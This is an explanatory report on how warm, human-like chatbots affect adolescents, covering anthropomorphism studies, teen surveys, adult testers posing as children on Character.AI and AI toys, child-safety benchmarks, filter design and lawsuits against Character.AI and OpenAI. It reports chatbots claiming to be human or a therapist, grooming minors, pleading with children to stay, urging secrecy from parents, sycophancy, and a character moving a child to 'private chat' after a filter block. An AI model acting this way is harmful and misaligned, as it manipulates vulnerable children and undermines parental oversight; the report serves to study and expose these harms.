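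The paper calls these adolescents "socially and emotionally vulnerable", which is rather strong for the group as a whole, since they made up two-thirds of the sample and their average anxiety was close to the national norm. The few who preferred the plain chatbot were unusually calm. Still, a survey by the British charity Internet Matters is consistent with the experiment. It found that 35% of children aged 9 to 17 felt that chatting with an AI was like talking to a friend, compared with 50% of those with special educational needs or certain health conditions (reported in Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026, *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*).

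Unhappy adolescents may look for comfort in a warm chatbot, or time spent with such chatbots may have damaged their relationships, since 58% of the sample had already used a companion app. A third factor, such as how their parents treat them, could also explain both. A study cited by Kim and colleagues suggests that the unhappiness sometimes comes first. Huang and colleagues (2024) followed adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression at 13 predicted later use of technology for company and escape, which in turn can increase dependence on AI.

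### From liking a chatbot to being misled by it

The experiment didn't test whether adolescents can detect manipulation. Both chatbots gave sensible advice and neither had a hidden goal, so trusting the warm one a little more would have done no harm. To learn whether warmth conceals manipulation, researchers would have to give a warm chatbot and a plain one the same hidden goal and see which one adolescents suspected. The closest evidence from adults is mildly reassuring. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm style made no significant difference to how much flattery changed people's judgement of a conflict.

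The parents rated both chatbots too, but the paper analyses only the adolescents' ratings, so the results also don't show whether adolescents respond to warmth more strongly than adults do.

Reading about someone else's bad day is also different from confiding in a chatbot about your own. A reader has no history with the chatbot and needs nothing from it, so a real conversation could produce a much stronger attachment, or a weaker one if the same reassurance became tiresome when repeated over several evenings.

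Conversations like the ones in the experiment make up a small part of what children type to chatbots. For *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Maheux and colleagues collected the keystrokes of 3,363 young Americans whose parents had installed a monitoring app. They counted each day that a child used a particular AI app. Children used the app as a tool, for example for schoolwork, on 62% of those days, chatted with it as a friend on 6%, and engaged in romantic role-play on 8%. Children who know that a parent is monitoring the phone may hold back.

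### Why people see minds in machines

The adolescents knew that both chatbots were AI, yet they rated the warm one as very human-like. A widely used explanation comes from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*. They argue that three things encourage anthropomorphism:

- Knowledge of people: everyone knows from the inside what it is like to be a person, so this is the easiest model to apply when something behaves a bit like one.
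- The wish to understand: it is easier to predict what a thing will do by supposing that it wants something. In five studies, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, found that people attributed more human qualities to things that seemed unpredictable.
- The wish for company: people who lack human contact are more inclined to find it elsewhere.

All three apply to the student in the story. The chatbot says "I care," as a friend would, its next reply is hard to predict, and the student has just been ignored all day. The wish for company would also explain why adolescents with poorer family relationships tended to choose the warm chatbot.

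Language makes the impression of a mind especially strong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that Descartes thought using words aptly in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. This was a safe rule for centuries because only people could keep up a varied conversation. Chatbots can now do so, and people still hear a mind behind the words. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, which persists even when people know they are looking at a cloud.

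### How it changes with age

Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies of under-18s using chatbots built on language models in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*. In 20 of the studies, children formed a social tie with the chatbot, treating it as a playmate, teacher, close friend or parent. In 12, they explained its behaviour in human terms, especially when it failed. Some decided that a silent chatbot was hungry, tired or dead.

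Ten studies used non-human characters such as a tree, an emu or a cartoon cat, and children still responded to them as if they had minds. Jayathilake and Ma infer that giving a chatbot a robot's face may do little to make it seem like a machine, because the conversation creates the impression that it has a mind.

Children's attachment to chatbots seems to change as they grow. Children of all ages made friends with chatbots and asked them personal questions. They began to confide secrets and family conflicts from about age seven, and romantic attachments appeared only from about twelve. Children under about seven showed no sign of understanding a chatbot's standard disclaimers, such as a reminder that it is an AI language model, while some older children could predict when one was coming.

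These age patterns are tentative. Few of the studies included children under six, so a behaviour may be unreported at that age only because nobody looked for it. Jayathilake and Ma counted a study that covered several age groups as evidence for each group, and their finding about romance comes from a single study. Most of the studies lasted one or a few sessions, and 28 of the 35 used OpenAI's models, many of which are now old.

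Within the narrower range of 11 to 15, Kim and colleagues found no link between age and how human the chatbots seemed. Younger adolescents trusted the warm chatbot slightly more, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. The experiments on selective trust in robots showed that children don't reliably become warier of machines as they grow up.

### "It is a machine" and "it is my friend"

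In eight of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children held two views of a chatbot at once. A child might explain that people had programmed it and then ask about its favourite colour or whether it felt happy. Jayathilake and Ma interpret this as willing suspension of disbelief rather than confusion about reality. They are probably right about many children, who also talk to teddy bears without expecting an answer, but a chatbot does answer, in ways that a company decides.

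Teenagers are more likely than small children to know that a chatbot is software, but for several reasons this may not protect them.

Like the adults in the goodbye experiments, teenagers may react emotionally to a chatbot they know is software. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. One user knew the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

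Teenagers may also be drawn to a chatbot partly because they know it is a machine and assume it won't laugh at them or tell anyone at school. Some of the Reddit users confided in a chatbot because there was no person there to judge them. A teenager who thinks this way may lower their guard and reveal insecurities that a manipulative chatbot could use.

And, as with the shop's chatbot, knowing that the speaker is software doesn't reveal what its operator wants.

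Reminders that a machine isn't human seem to have some effect. Kim and colleagues cite experiments by van Straten and colleagues in which children felt less close to a social robot, and trusted it less, when it said it lacked human psychological abilities. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, the plain chatbot seemed less human than the warm one, but its human-likeness score of 3.30 was still above the middle of the scale. Part of that score reflects how clearly the chatbot communicated, which is no longer a particularly human quality.

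### Social approval and self-control in adolescence

The usual argument that teenagers are more susceptible than adults comes from research on the developing brain, which Neugnot-Cerioli summarises. During adolescence, the systems that respond to rewards and emotions tend to mature before the prefrontal systems that support impulse control and planning. Teenagers also turn from their parents towards their peers and become more sensitive to approval and rejection. They can reason well about neutral questions but are more prone to take risks when emotions, immediate rewards or other people's reactions are involved.

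If this carries over to chatbots, a 14-year-old could explain in class how a chatbot works and still be unable to stop using one at midnight when it tells them that nobody else understands them. The argument would then be about children's ability to use what they know under pressure. Similarly, a child can understand advertising but forget about it while watching an entertaining video.

The general pattern of development is well supported, but applying it to chatbots is an inference. The research on social influence that Neugnot-Cerioli cites is about influence from people, mostly other teenagers. A chatbot's praise may matter less to a teenager than a classmate's because it brings no standing at school, or it may matter more because it never runs out. None of the cited studies compares how teenagers and adults respond to a chatbot's approval. The report also relies heavily on consultations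 with experts, and Kim was one of its contributors, so its agreement with the experiment isn't independent confirmation.

Neugnot-Cerioli is also concerned that teenagers may not learn to revise their expectations and repair friendships. Arguments, embarrassment and rejection teach these skills, and a chatbot that always agrees offers few such experiences. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, calls these moments "little building blocks" for later relationships. Only longer studies can show whether chatbots replace these moments or fill hours that a lonely teenager would have spent alone.

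### Comfort and practice from warm chatbots

One argument for warm chatbots is that they can reduce loneliness. Kim and colleagues cite research by De Freitas, who also led the audit of manipulative goodbyes, which found that adults felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion because they felt heard. If a few kind sentences also make a 12-year-old whose classmates ignore them feel less lonely, that is a real benefit, even though no one means those sentences.

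The evidence on young people is more limited. Jayathilake and Ma cite one review that found AI agents moderately effective at reducing depressive symptoms, and another that found them promising for helping young children learn about their own feelings. In some of the studies they reviewed, chatbots adjusted their questions to a child's progress or encouraged a child who had gone quiet. Jayathilake and Ma also cite research that found chatbots too predictable and inaccurate to intervene in complex cases of bullying.

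Some teenagers apparently use chatbots to practise talking to people. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one user practised romantic conversations with an AI and then felt confident enough to tell a crush. Another found it easier to describe panic through a made-up scene than directly. A third had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. The researchers couldn't verify anyone's age, and people who post about their chatbots may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Still, these accounts are a reason to take seriously what teenagers could lose under a ban.

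Most of this evidence doesn't show that the warmth itself helps. A chatbot may reduce distress because it suggests a useful exercise or is available at 2 a.m., and a plain one could do both. But Babel and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can work well as a tutor or companion if it keeps denying that it has intentions. Kim and colleagues' experiment can't settle whether warmth helps, because none of the participants received any help.

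What a chatbot encourages a teenager to do probably matters at least as much as its tone. The experts whom Neugnot-Cerioli consulted had more confidence in systems with a clear purpose that support a young person's life offline. By that standard, the warm chatbot in the experiment did quite well, since it sent the student back to talk to the group. A companion app may sound just as warm while pleading with a user to stay.

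## What teenagers report and what testers posing as children found

The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment judged chats that researchers had written. To learn what happens in real products, researchers have questioned teenagers, talked to chatbots while posing as children, and had language models play the user.

### A survey of 3,466 teenagers

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who direct the Cyberbullying Research Center, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 and published the results in the *Journal of Adolescence* in 2026. They asked chatbot users about 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe experience, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. The table combines the university's figures with those in Gallagher's *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (2026).

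| What users reported | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 13 experiences | 47.1% |
| The chatbot asked for personal information and made them uncomfortable | 32.3% |
| They felt manipulated or pressured | 23.1% |
| It encouraged unethical or illegal behaviour | 18.7% |
| It shared false information about them | 17% |
| It promoted self-harm or suicide | 13–15% |
| It was dishonest | 12.1% |

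The university describes the 47.1% once as a share of users and once as a share of everyone surveyed. Gallagher gives it as a share of users, which is probably right. If so, about 14% of all American teenagers have felt manipulated or pressured by a chatbot, since 60.2% of the sample had used one (0.602 × 0.231).

Users reported manipulation or pressure almost twice as often as dishonesty, which is only one way to manipulate someone.

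Compared with older teenagers, thirteen-year-olds reported more personal questions that made them uncomfortable, more pressure to reveal secrets, and more encouragement to do risky or illegal things or harm themselves. They were about as likely as older teenagers to use chatbots, so higher use doesn't explain the gap. The university doesn't give percentages by age or mention an age gap in feeling manipulated. The gaps it does mention are weak evidence about detection, because a child can notice that a question is uncomfortable without working out why the chatbot asked it.

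### What teenagers miss and what they mistake

A teenager can report only the manipulation they noticed. Most adults in the book experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was promoting sponsored books.

Teenagers may also count things as manipulation that weren't. A chatbot that keeps urging an upset user to call a helpline may feel pushy, and one that asks where the user lives may be looking for a local number. In role-play, a teenager who asks a pirate character to plan a robbery could truthfully report that a chatbot encouraged a crime. Gallagher uses the 18.7% figure both for chatbots that encourage bad behaviour and for teenagers who use role-play to get around safety filters, but the university's account supports only the first use.

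Because of these errors, the survey could show 23% whether manipulation was common or rare. It would show 23% if chatbots manipulated 90% of teenage users, a quarter of those users noticed, and 5% of the users who weren't manipulated thought they had been. It would also show 23% if chatbots manipulated only 10% of users, four in five of those users noticed, and one in six of the users who weren't manipulated thought they had been.

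Some teenagers also answer inaccurately because they worry about who will see their answers. *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?* reports on 17,729 students who were asked about privacy in health research. About 13% said this worry had affected the accuracy of their answers.

### What young Reddit users describe

Posts that teenagers write for each other can reveal experiences that a questionnaire doesn't ask about. Namvarpour and colleagues found their 3,930 posts by searching 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse. They used a language model to pick out teenagers' posts. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labeled "teen" were labeled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have selected. The researchers sorted 17,053 quotations into 53 topics.

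Some users described characters that drifted into unwanted romance or sex. Others wrote about becoming dependent on a companion or falling behind at school. Model changes and service interruptions also affected how much control users felt they had.

The posts show what kinds of trouble young users describe, but not how common each kind is, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress. Like the survey, the posts leave out any manipulation the writer never noticed.

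### Fifty hours on Character.AI

Testers can record what a chatbot writes even when a child would not notice anything wrong. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adults spent about 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to minors. ParentsTogether Action ran the test with the Heat Initiative, and both groups campaign for children's online safety.

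The testers invented five children aged 12 to 15, including Emma, a lonely 13-year-old with autism and depression, and Amir, a 14-year-old who had just moved to a new state. They chose characters that would appeal to each child and already had at least 5,000 interactions with users. They told every character the child's age within the first five minutes. After 15 minutes with each character, they dropped those that gave repetitive replies, then had longer conversations with the remaining 26.

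The testers counted each reply with harmful content as one harmful interaction. They found 669, or about one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | An adult character courts a child and asks for secrecy |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | A character claims to be human or to feel abandoned |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A character suggests staging a kidnapping |
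| Mental health risks | 58 | A character advises a child to stop taking prescribed medication |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A character sympathises with a racist idea |

A character called Autism Therapist told Emma it was a real person with years of training. Other characters questioned the judgement of adults who told the child the character was an AI. When testers took breaks, many characters sent messages asking them to come back, similar to the pleas companion apps send when users say goodbye.

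The testers sometimes led the conversation. Amir told Gwen Stacy, a superhero character, that school and his parents were keeping them apart. She first suggested negotiating with his parents or using his free time better. When he then proposed sneaking his phone into school, she called it a great idea and explained how to hide the phone. A real 14-year-old might well say the same things, but most users presumably don't, so the count isn't an estimate of what an ordinary child encounters.

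The sponsors also had a reason to look for harm. Shelby Knox, a campaign director at ParentsTogether Action, told Motherly that policymakers should prohibit chatbots designed to form emotional bonds with children. But the group published its full transcripts, so others can check its judgements. The test is good evidence that Character.AI's safeguards failed on accounts registered to minors in 2025, before the company banned open-ended chat for them.

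*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a more uniform test, in which researchers posing as troubled teenagers proposed the same six bad ideas to each of ten chatbots. The chatbots endorsed the ideas in 19 of 60 cases. None supported using cocaine and only one supported bringing a knife to school, but nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. They were apparently less likely to endorse an obviously dangerous idea than one that sounded harmless.

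### Toys that don't want to stop playing

Much younger children may talk to a chatbot inside a toy. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four such toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published by the consumer group U.S. PIRG. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists a stuffed rocket, a teddy bear and two robots, for children between 3 and 12. Two of the toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* quotes the group describing toys that "act dismayed when you say you have to leave".

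Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko robot to a Senate hearing in January 2026 and said it tells children things like "please don't go!" and "take me with you". Her account is not a test result.

For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media tested three toys, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, with accounts for children aged 6 to 13. When a tester using a six-year-old's account ignored Bondu, it sent several follow-up messages. In response to a concern about overuse, it replied, "I'm real as your friend." When asked whether they could talk all night, Miko 3 answered, "Of course." It also restarted a nursery rhyme twice after a tester pressed the stop button. Common Sense Media treats the restarts as a technical fault, which seems right, but a small child would still have trouble making the toy stop.

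Common Sense Media rated 27% of the toys' outputs as unsuitable for children, in tests that deliberately raised subjects such as drugs and self-harm. Among parents whose children use AI toys, 4% said that a toy had said something inappropriate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of replies in those tests and the second is a share of parents. A third of those parents didn't know whether their child's toy had said anything inappropriate, so their reports can't show how often this happens.

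### Language models that play the user

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), an automated test, sent seven models the same 500 messages involving risks to children. Language models wrote the messages, and three language models graded the replies. The graders agreed with parents' ratings about as well as parents agreed with each other. However, all three graders were also among the models tested, and Claude Opus 4.6's grades received 70% of the weight.

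The share of unacceptable replies ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. A child seeks help or company in only four of the twelve risk categories. In the other eight, someone wants help to harm a child, so the overall figures don't measure how the models treat young users. In the emotional dependency category, Claude Fable 5 failed 17% of the time and GPT-5.5 failed 44%.

One message in that category came from a child whose parents had taken away their phone because of an AI friend. Kimi K2 suggested reaching it through a library computer or school tablet and wrote, "I'll be waiting every single time."

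Every CAREBench test ends after one reply, whereas *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) simulated 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. Claude Sonnet 4 played a user who began with an ordinary request. In the control conversations, the user formed no bond with the chatbot. In the others, the user treated it as human, grew attached to it, relied on it for decisions, or did all three. Graders scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the bond.

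Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. When the user did all three, Grok and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. The size of these gaps is uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main grader, and a second grader, GPT-5.2, gave a different result in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The two graders ranked the models in almost the same order.

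The simulated users in CoMPASS were all adults, aged 22 to 58, because Singh and colleagues thought that scoring replies to a minor by different standards would confuse the results. Most of the pressure toward attachment also came from the simulated user, so the scores mainly measure how readily a chatbot goes along with a growing attachment, not how often it starts one.

### Why checking one message at a time isn't enough

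The Gwen Stacy chatbot told Amir that it had missed him, that he was never alone, and that he didn't need validation from anyone else. Each remark could be harmless in a story about friends, but together they encouraged a lonely boy to rely on the chatbot instead of his classmates.

Suppose a filter blocks any reply with at least a 50% chance of persuading a child to do something harmful, such as staying up all night. A reply with a 5% chance passes. But if a chatbot sends 40 such replies and their effects are independent, the chance that at least one persuades the child is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Lowering the limit to 5% would block these replies, but also many ordinary kind ones.

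In the Character.AI test, the platform's filter blocked some sexual messages to the invented children, but the conversations continued. After one message was blocked, a character urged the 12-year-old persona to move to a "private chat".

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined what 17 safety systems and benchmarks look for. Of the 144 categories it could classify, 104 describe the model's output, such as erotica or help with a crime. Another 25 describe the user's intentions, and only 15 describe the user's condition or the effect on the user. Fourteen of those 15 come from research benchmarks. The other is OpenAI's category for self-harm, so none of the filters examined had a label for a child who is becoming dependent on a chatbot.

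Egal and Taskin mainly studied how chatbots respond to children who mention abuse. They sent five scripted disclosures to six chatbots, and none of the 30 replies included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists recommend. All six chatbots recognised the danger when a child explicitly described a friend's abuse, but they did much worse when a child mentioned their own injury in passing. Egal and Taskin didn't examine how much of a conversation each filter reads at once.

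A filter that scanned whole conversations would be more likely to detect gradual pressure, but children would lose some privacy. It would still have to distinguish manipulation from friendliness, and in DISARM, even the researchers often disagreed about which tactics a reply used.

### The rate nobody has measured

The survey, the tests by adults and the automated tests all indicate that chatbots sometimes pressure young people or encourage an unhealthy attachment. The tests also show large differences between products. CAREBench and CoMPASS both found that Claude models resisted such attachments better than Grok models, though both tests relied heavily on a Claude model as grader.

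The numbers from these studies can't be combined into an overall rate. The 23.1% in the survey is the share of users who felt manipulated, whether once or every day. The 173 manipulative replies on Character.AI came from 50 hours of conversation with selected characters. The failure rates in CAREBench are shares of replies to messages written to expose weaknesses.

In the survey, 49.2% of users had turned to a chatbot for emotional or mental health support. But Maheux and colleagues analysed what young people typed to chatbots and found that requests for support with psychological problems were relatively rare. The survey counted people rather than conversations, so both findings can be true if many teenagers ask for support occasionally.

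No study has measured the share of minors' chats in which a chatbot manipulates them. To do that, researchers would need a representative sample of conversations that includes the chatbot's replies, and a reliable way to identify manipulation. Maheux and colleagues also call for representative samples. Chatbot companies have far more conversations to sample from, but they don't always know which users are children.

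## The lawsuits over Character.AI and ChatGPT

In 2024, American parents began suing chatbot companies, claiming that the companies had broken the law in how they designed or advertised their products. State governments began filing similar suits in 2026. A court can decide such a case by looking at one product, without knowing how often chatbots manipulate minors.

Most of what the public knows about these cases is allegation, because it comes from complaints, which give only the plaintiff's side. Judges have decided very little so far, and neither of the two best-known cases appears to have reached a verdict.

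### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI to talk to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app. She alleges that the chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death, the Associated Press reports.

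Garcia's suit was largely about how the company had built the app. It alleged that the chatbots passed themselves off as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. Her legal claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and a breach of Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticised the app's memory, which she said captures a psychiatric profile of children.

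The allegation about a fake therapist is believable because ParentsTogether Action's testers later met a character that also claimed to be a therapist. But that test can't show what Sewell believed. The app also displayed a notice that its characters' messages were made up, so a jury would have had to decide whether the chatbots could mislead a 14-year-old despite it.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. It argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars suits like this one. It said the amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument on 21 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. She also allowed the product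 liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

Some headlines overstated what the ruling decided. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal case. Conway didn't find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death, and she left the company free to raise the free-speech defence again. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this could give plaintiffs false hope.

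Free-speech advocates think the judge got it wrong. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-expression group FIRE, calls her analysis of the issue cursory, and *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also criticises the ruling. They have a point, because a chatbot's replies are words that people read for their meaning. A court can judge some features, such as the lack of an age check, without judging any words. That is much harder when a character begs a user to stay, because the design feature is the message itself.

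In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others without disclosing the terms. The settlement left undecided whether the app was defective, whether it deceived Sewell and whether its output counts as speech.

By then the company had changed its rules for minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, and limited them to two hours of it a day until then. Minors could still use characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories. The company also said it would introduce age checks, without which minors could easily get around the ban.

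### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Unlike Character.AI, ChatGPT is a general assistant that many teenagers use for homework.

The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family when he brought up his mental health, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its *Litigation Case Study*, the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for changes to technology, blames human-like design and a high level of sycophancy for the closeness that such chatbots create. The Raines' *Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and a breach of California's unfair competition law.

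The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but didn't end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). If they can prove this, it may be their most damaging claim, since ignoring a danger is harder to excuse than failing to notice it.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also cited "misuse" of ChatGPT and limits on its liability (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

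The 100 referrals don't contradict the parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and encourage secrecy in another. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, though it did not say this about Adam's case in particular.

*Raine v. OpenAI* was still under way in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article of the same name. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed, and California's courts have grouped many of those filed in the state into one coordinated proceeding.

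### Ten states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts, mainly under state consumer protection law. Texas sued on 23 October.

The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them and identifies the same main charge in all eight, that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states object even to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. They also present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent, and they accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

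Arizona also makes an allegation closer to the Raines'. It claims that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*).

The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. They also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*). This approach worked against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children, ending claims from nearly every state about teenagers and social media.

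*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Texas is asking for more, with Paxton, the state's attorney general, wanting a court to block minors from ChatGPT altogether and to require an outside evaluator's approval for new models. Paxton was running for the US Senate at the time with funding from Elon Musk, whose chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT. That's a reason to read the press releases sceptically, but the allegations could still be true.

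### What Florida's complaint alleges

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) bases a consumer deception case on the design of a chatbot. It begins with OpenAI's parental controls page, which describes ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind", according to Waagmeester's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The complaint disputes this with the words "Not so." It also objects to a LinkedIn post about how ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default, and to OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission.

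The complaint alleges that OpenAI uses several features to manipulate people into talking for longer:

- Sycophancy: ChatGPT affirms what users tell it and is reluctant to tell them "no".
- Memory: ChatGPT saves personal details and uses them to simulate a personal connection. The feature was on by default.
- Imitated feelings: ChatGPT speaks as "I" and presents itself as a friend, which leads users to confide in it.
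- Prolonged conversations: ChatGPT keeps suggesting further topics, which produces more training data and sells subscriptions.

OpenAI has admitted that its April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic. But the complaint alleges that the company designed sycophancy as a "feature" to manipulate users. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is evidence against such intent, at least in that case.

Some of the complaint's evidence is weak. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But "yes" is the right answer to many requests, such as help with a cover letter, so the ratio doesn't show how often ChatGPT agreed when it should have objected.

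Much of the research the complaint uses against ChatGPT is about chatbots in general. The complaint's figures on teenagers who have tried AI companions or felt manipulated come from surveys that covered many products. The complaint also says that one study is about attachment to "AI such as ChatGPT", but the phrase in the study's title is "AI companion chatbots".

The ten state lawsuits also aren't all based on independent investigations. Florida's complaint draws largely on news articles and other public reports (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and takes several of its most serious incidents from private lawsuits. The Texas petition cites some of the same incidents and repeats Florida's phrase "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026). The states may find stronger evidence once they can demand OpenAI's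 internal documents.

### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". The company introduced parental controls in September 2025 and ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards, in August 2026 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). According to Levy, OpenAI says the model for teenagers reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks. Users under 18 need a parent's permission.

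Florida alleges that these protections are easy to miss or avoid. In its complaint, which predates ChatGPT for Teens, the state says parents get alerts only if they and their child have linked their accounts, and then only in "limited situations". Parents can't ask to see what their child has told ChatGPT. One argument for that last restriction is that a teenager may be asking for advice about a violent parent.

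Florida and Texas both allege that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check "whatsoever". This seems too strong if it means that OpenAI doesn't try to identify minors, because its advertising rules refer to users it predicts are under 18, although predicting a user's age is not the same as verifying it.

OpenAI also told Levy that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. Neither figure rules out a serious problem for a minority. If 95% of teenage users spent 8 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent two hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. Teenagers who use it for homework may also confide in it.

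### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began studying companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information. Such orders let the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

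The FTC asked how the companies test their chatbots' safety as companions, limit children's use, and warn users and parents about the risks. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The answers could help show whether companies planned the manipulative goodbyes.

The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. New York and California have also led a multistate investigation of OpenAI since June that covers user engagement and the company's treatment of minors (ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*).

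### Why causation is hard to prove

In a wrongful death case, the family has to show that the company's conduct helped cause the death. This is difficult even if the chatbot's messages were appalling.

Distress may lead someone to turn to a chatbot, so heavy use before a death can be a symptom as well as a cause. OpenAI makes a version of this argument about Adam Raine. But earlier distress doesn't clear a company of blame, because a product can make a vulnerable person worse. That distress could even strengthen the case against the company if its systems had detected the danger.

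Both sides also choose what to quote. Plaintiffs present the worst messages from months of conversation, and the company counts the times its chatbot recommended help. A jury would need to see the whole chat history, including what the user wrote just before each reply and whether the chatbot's tone changed over time. Even that history would leave out what happened offline, at home, at school or in treatment.

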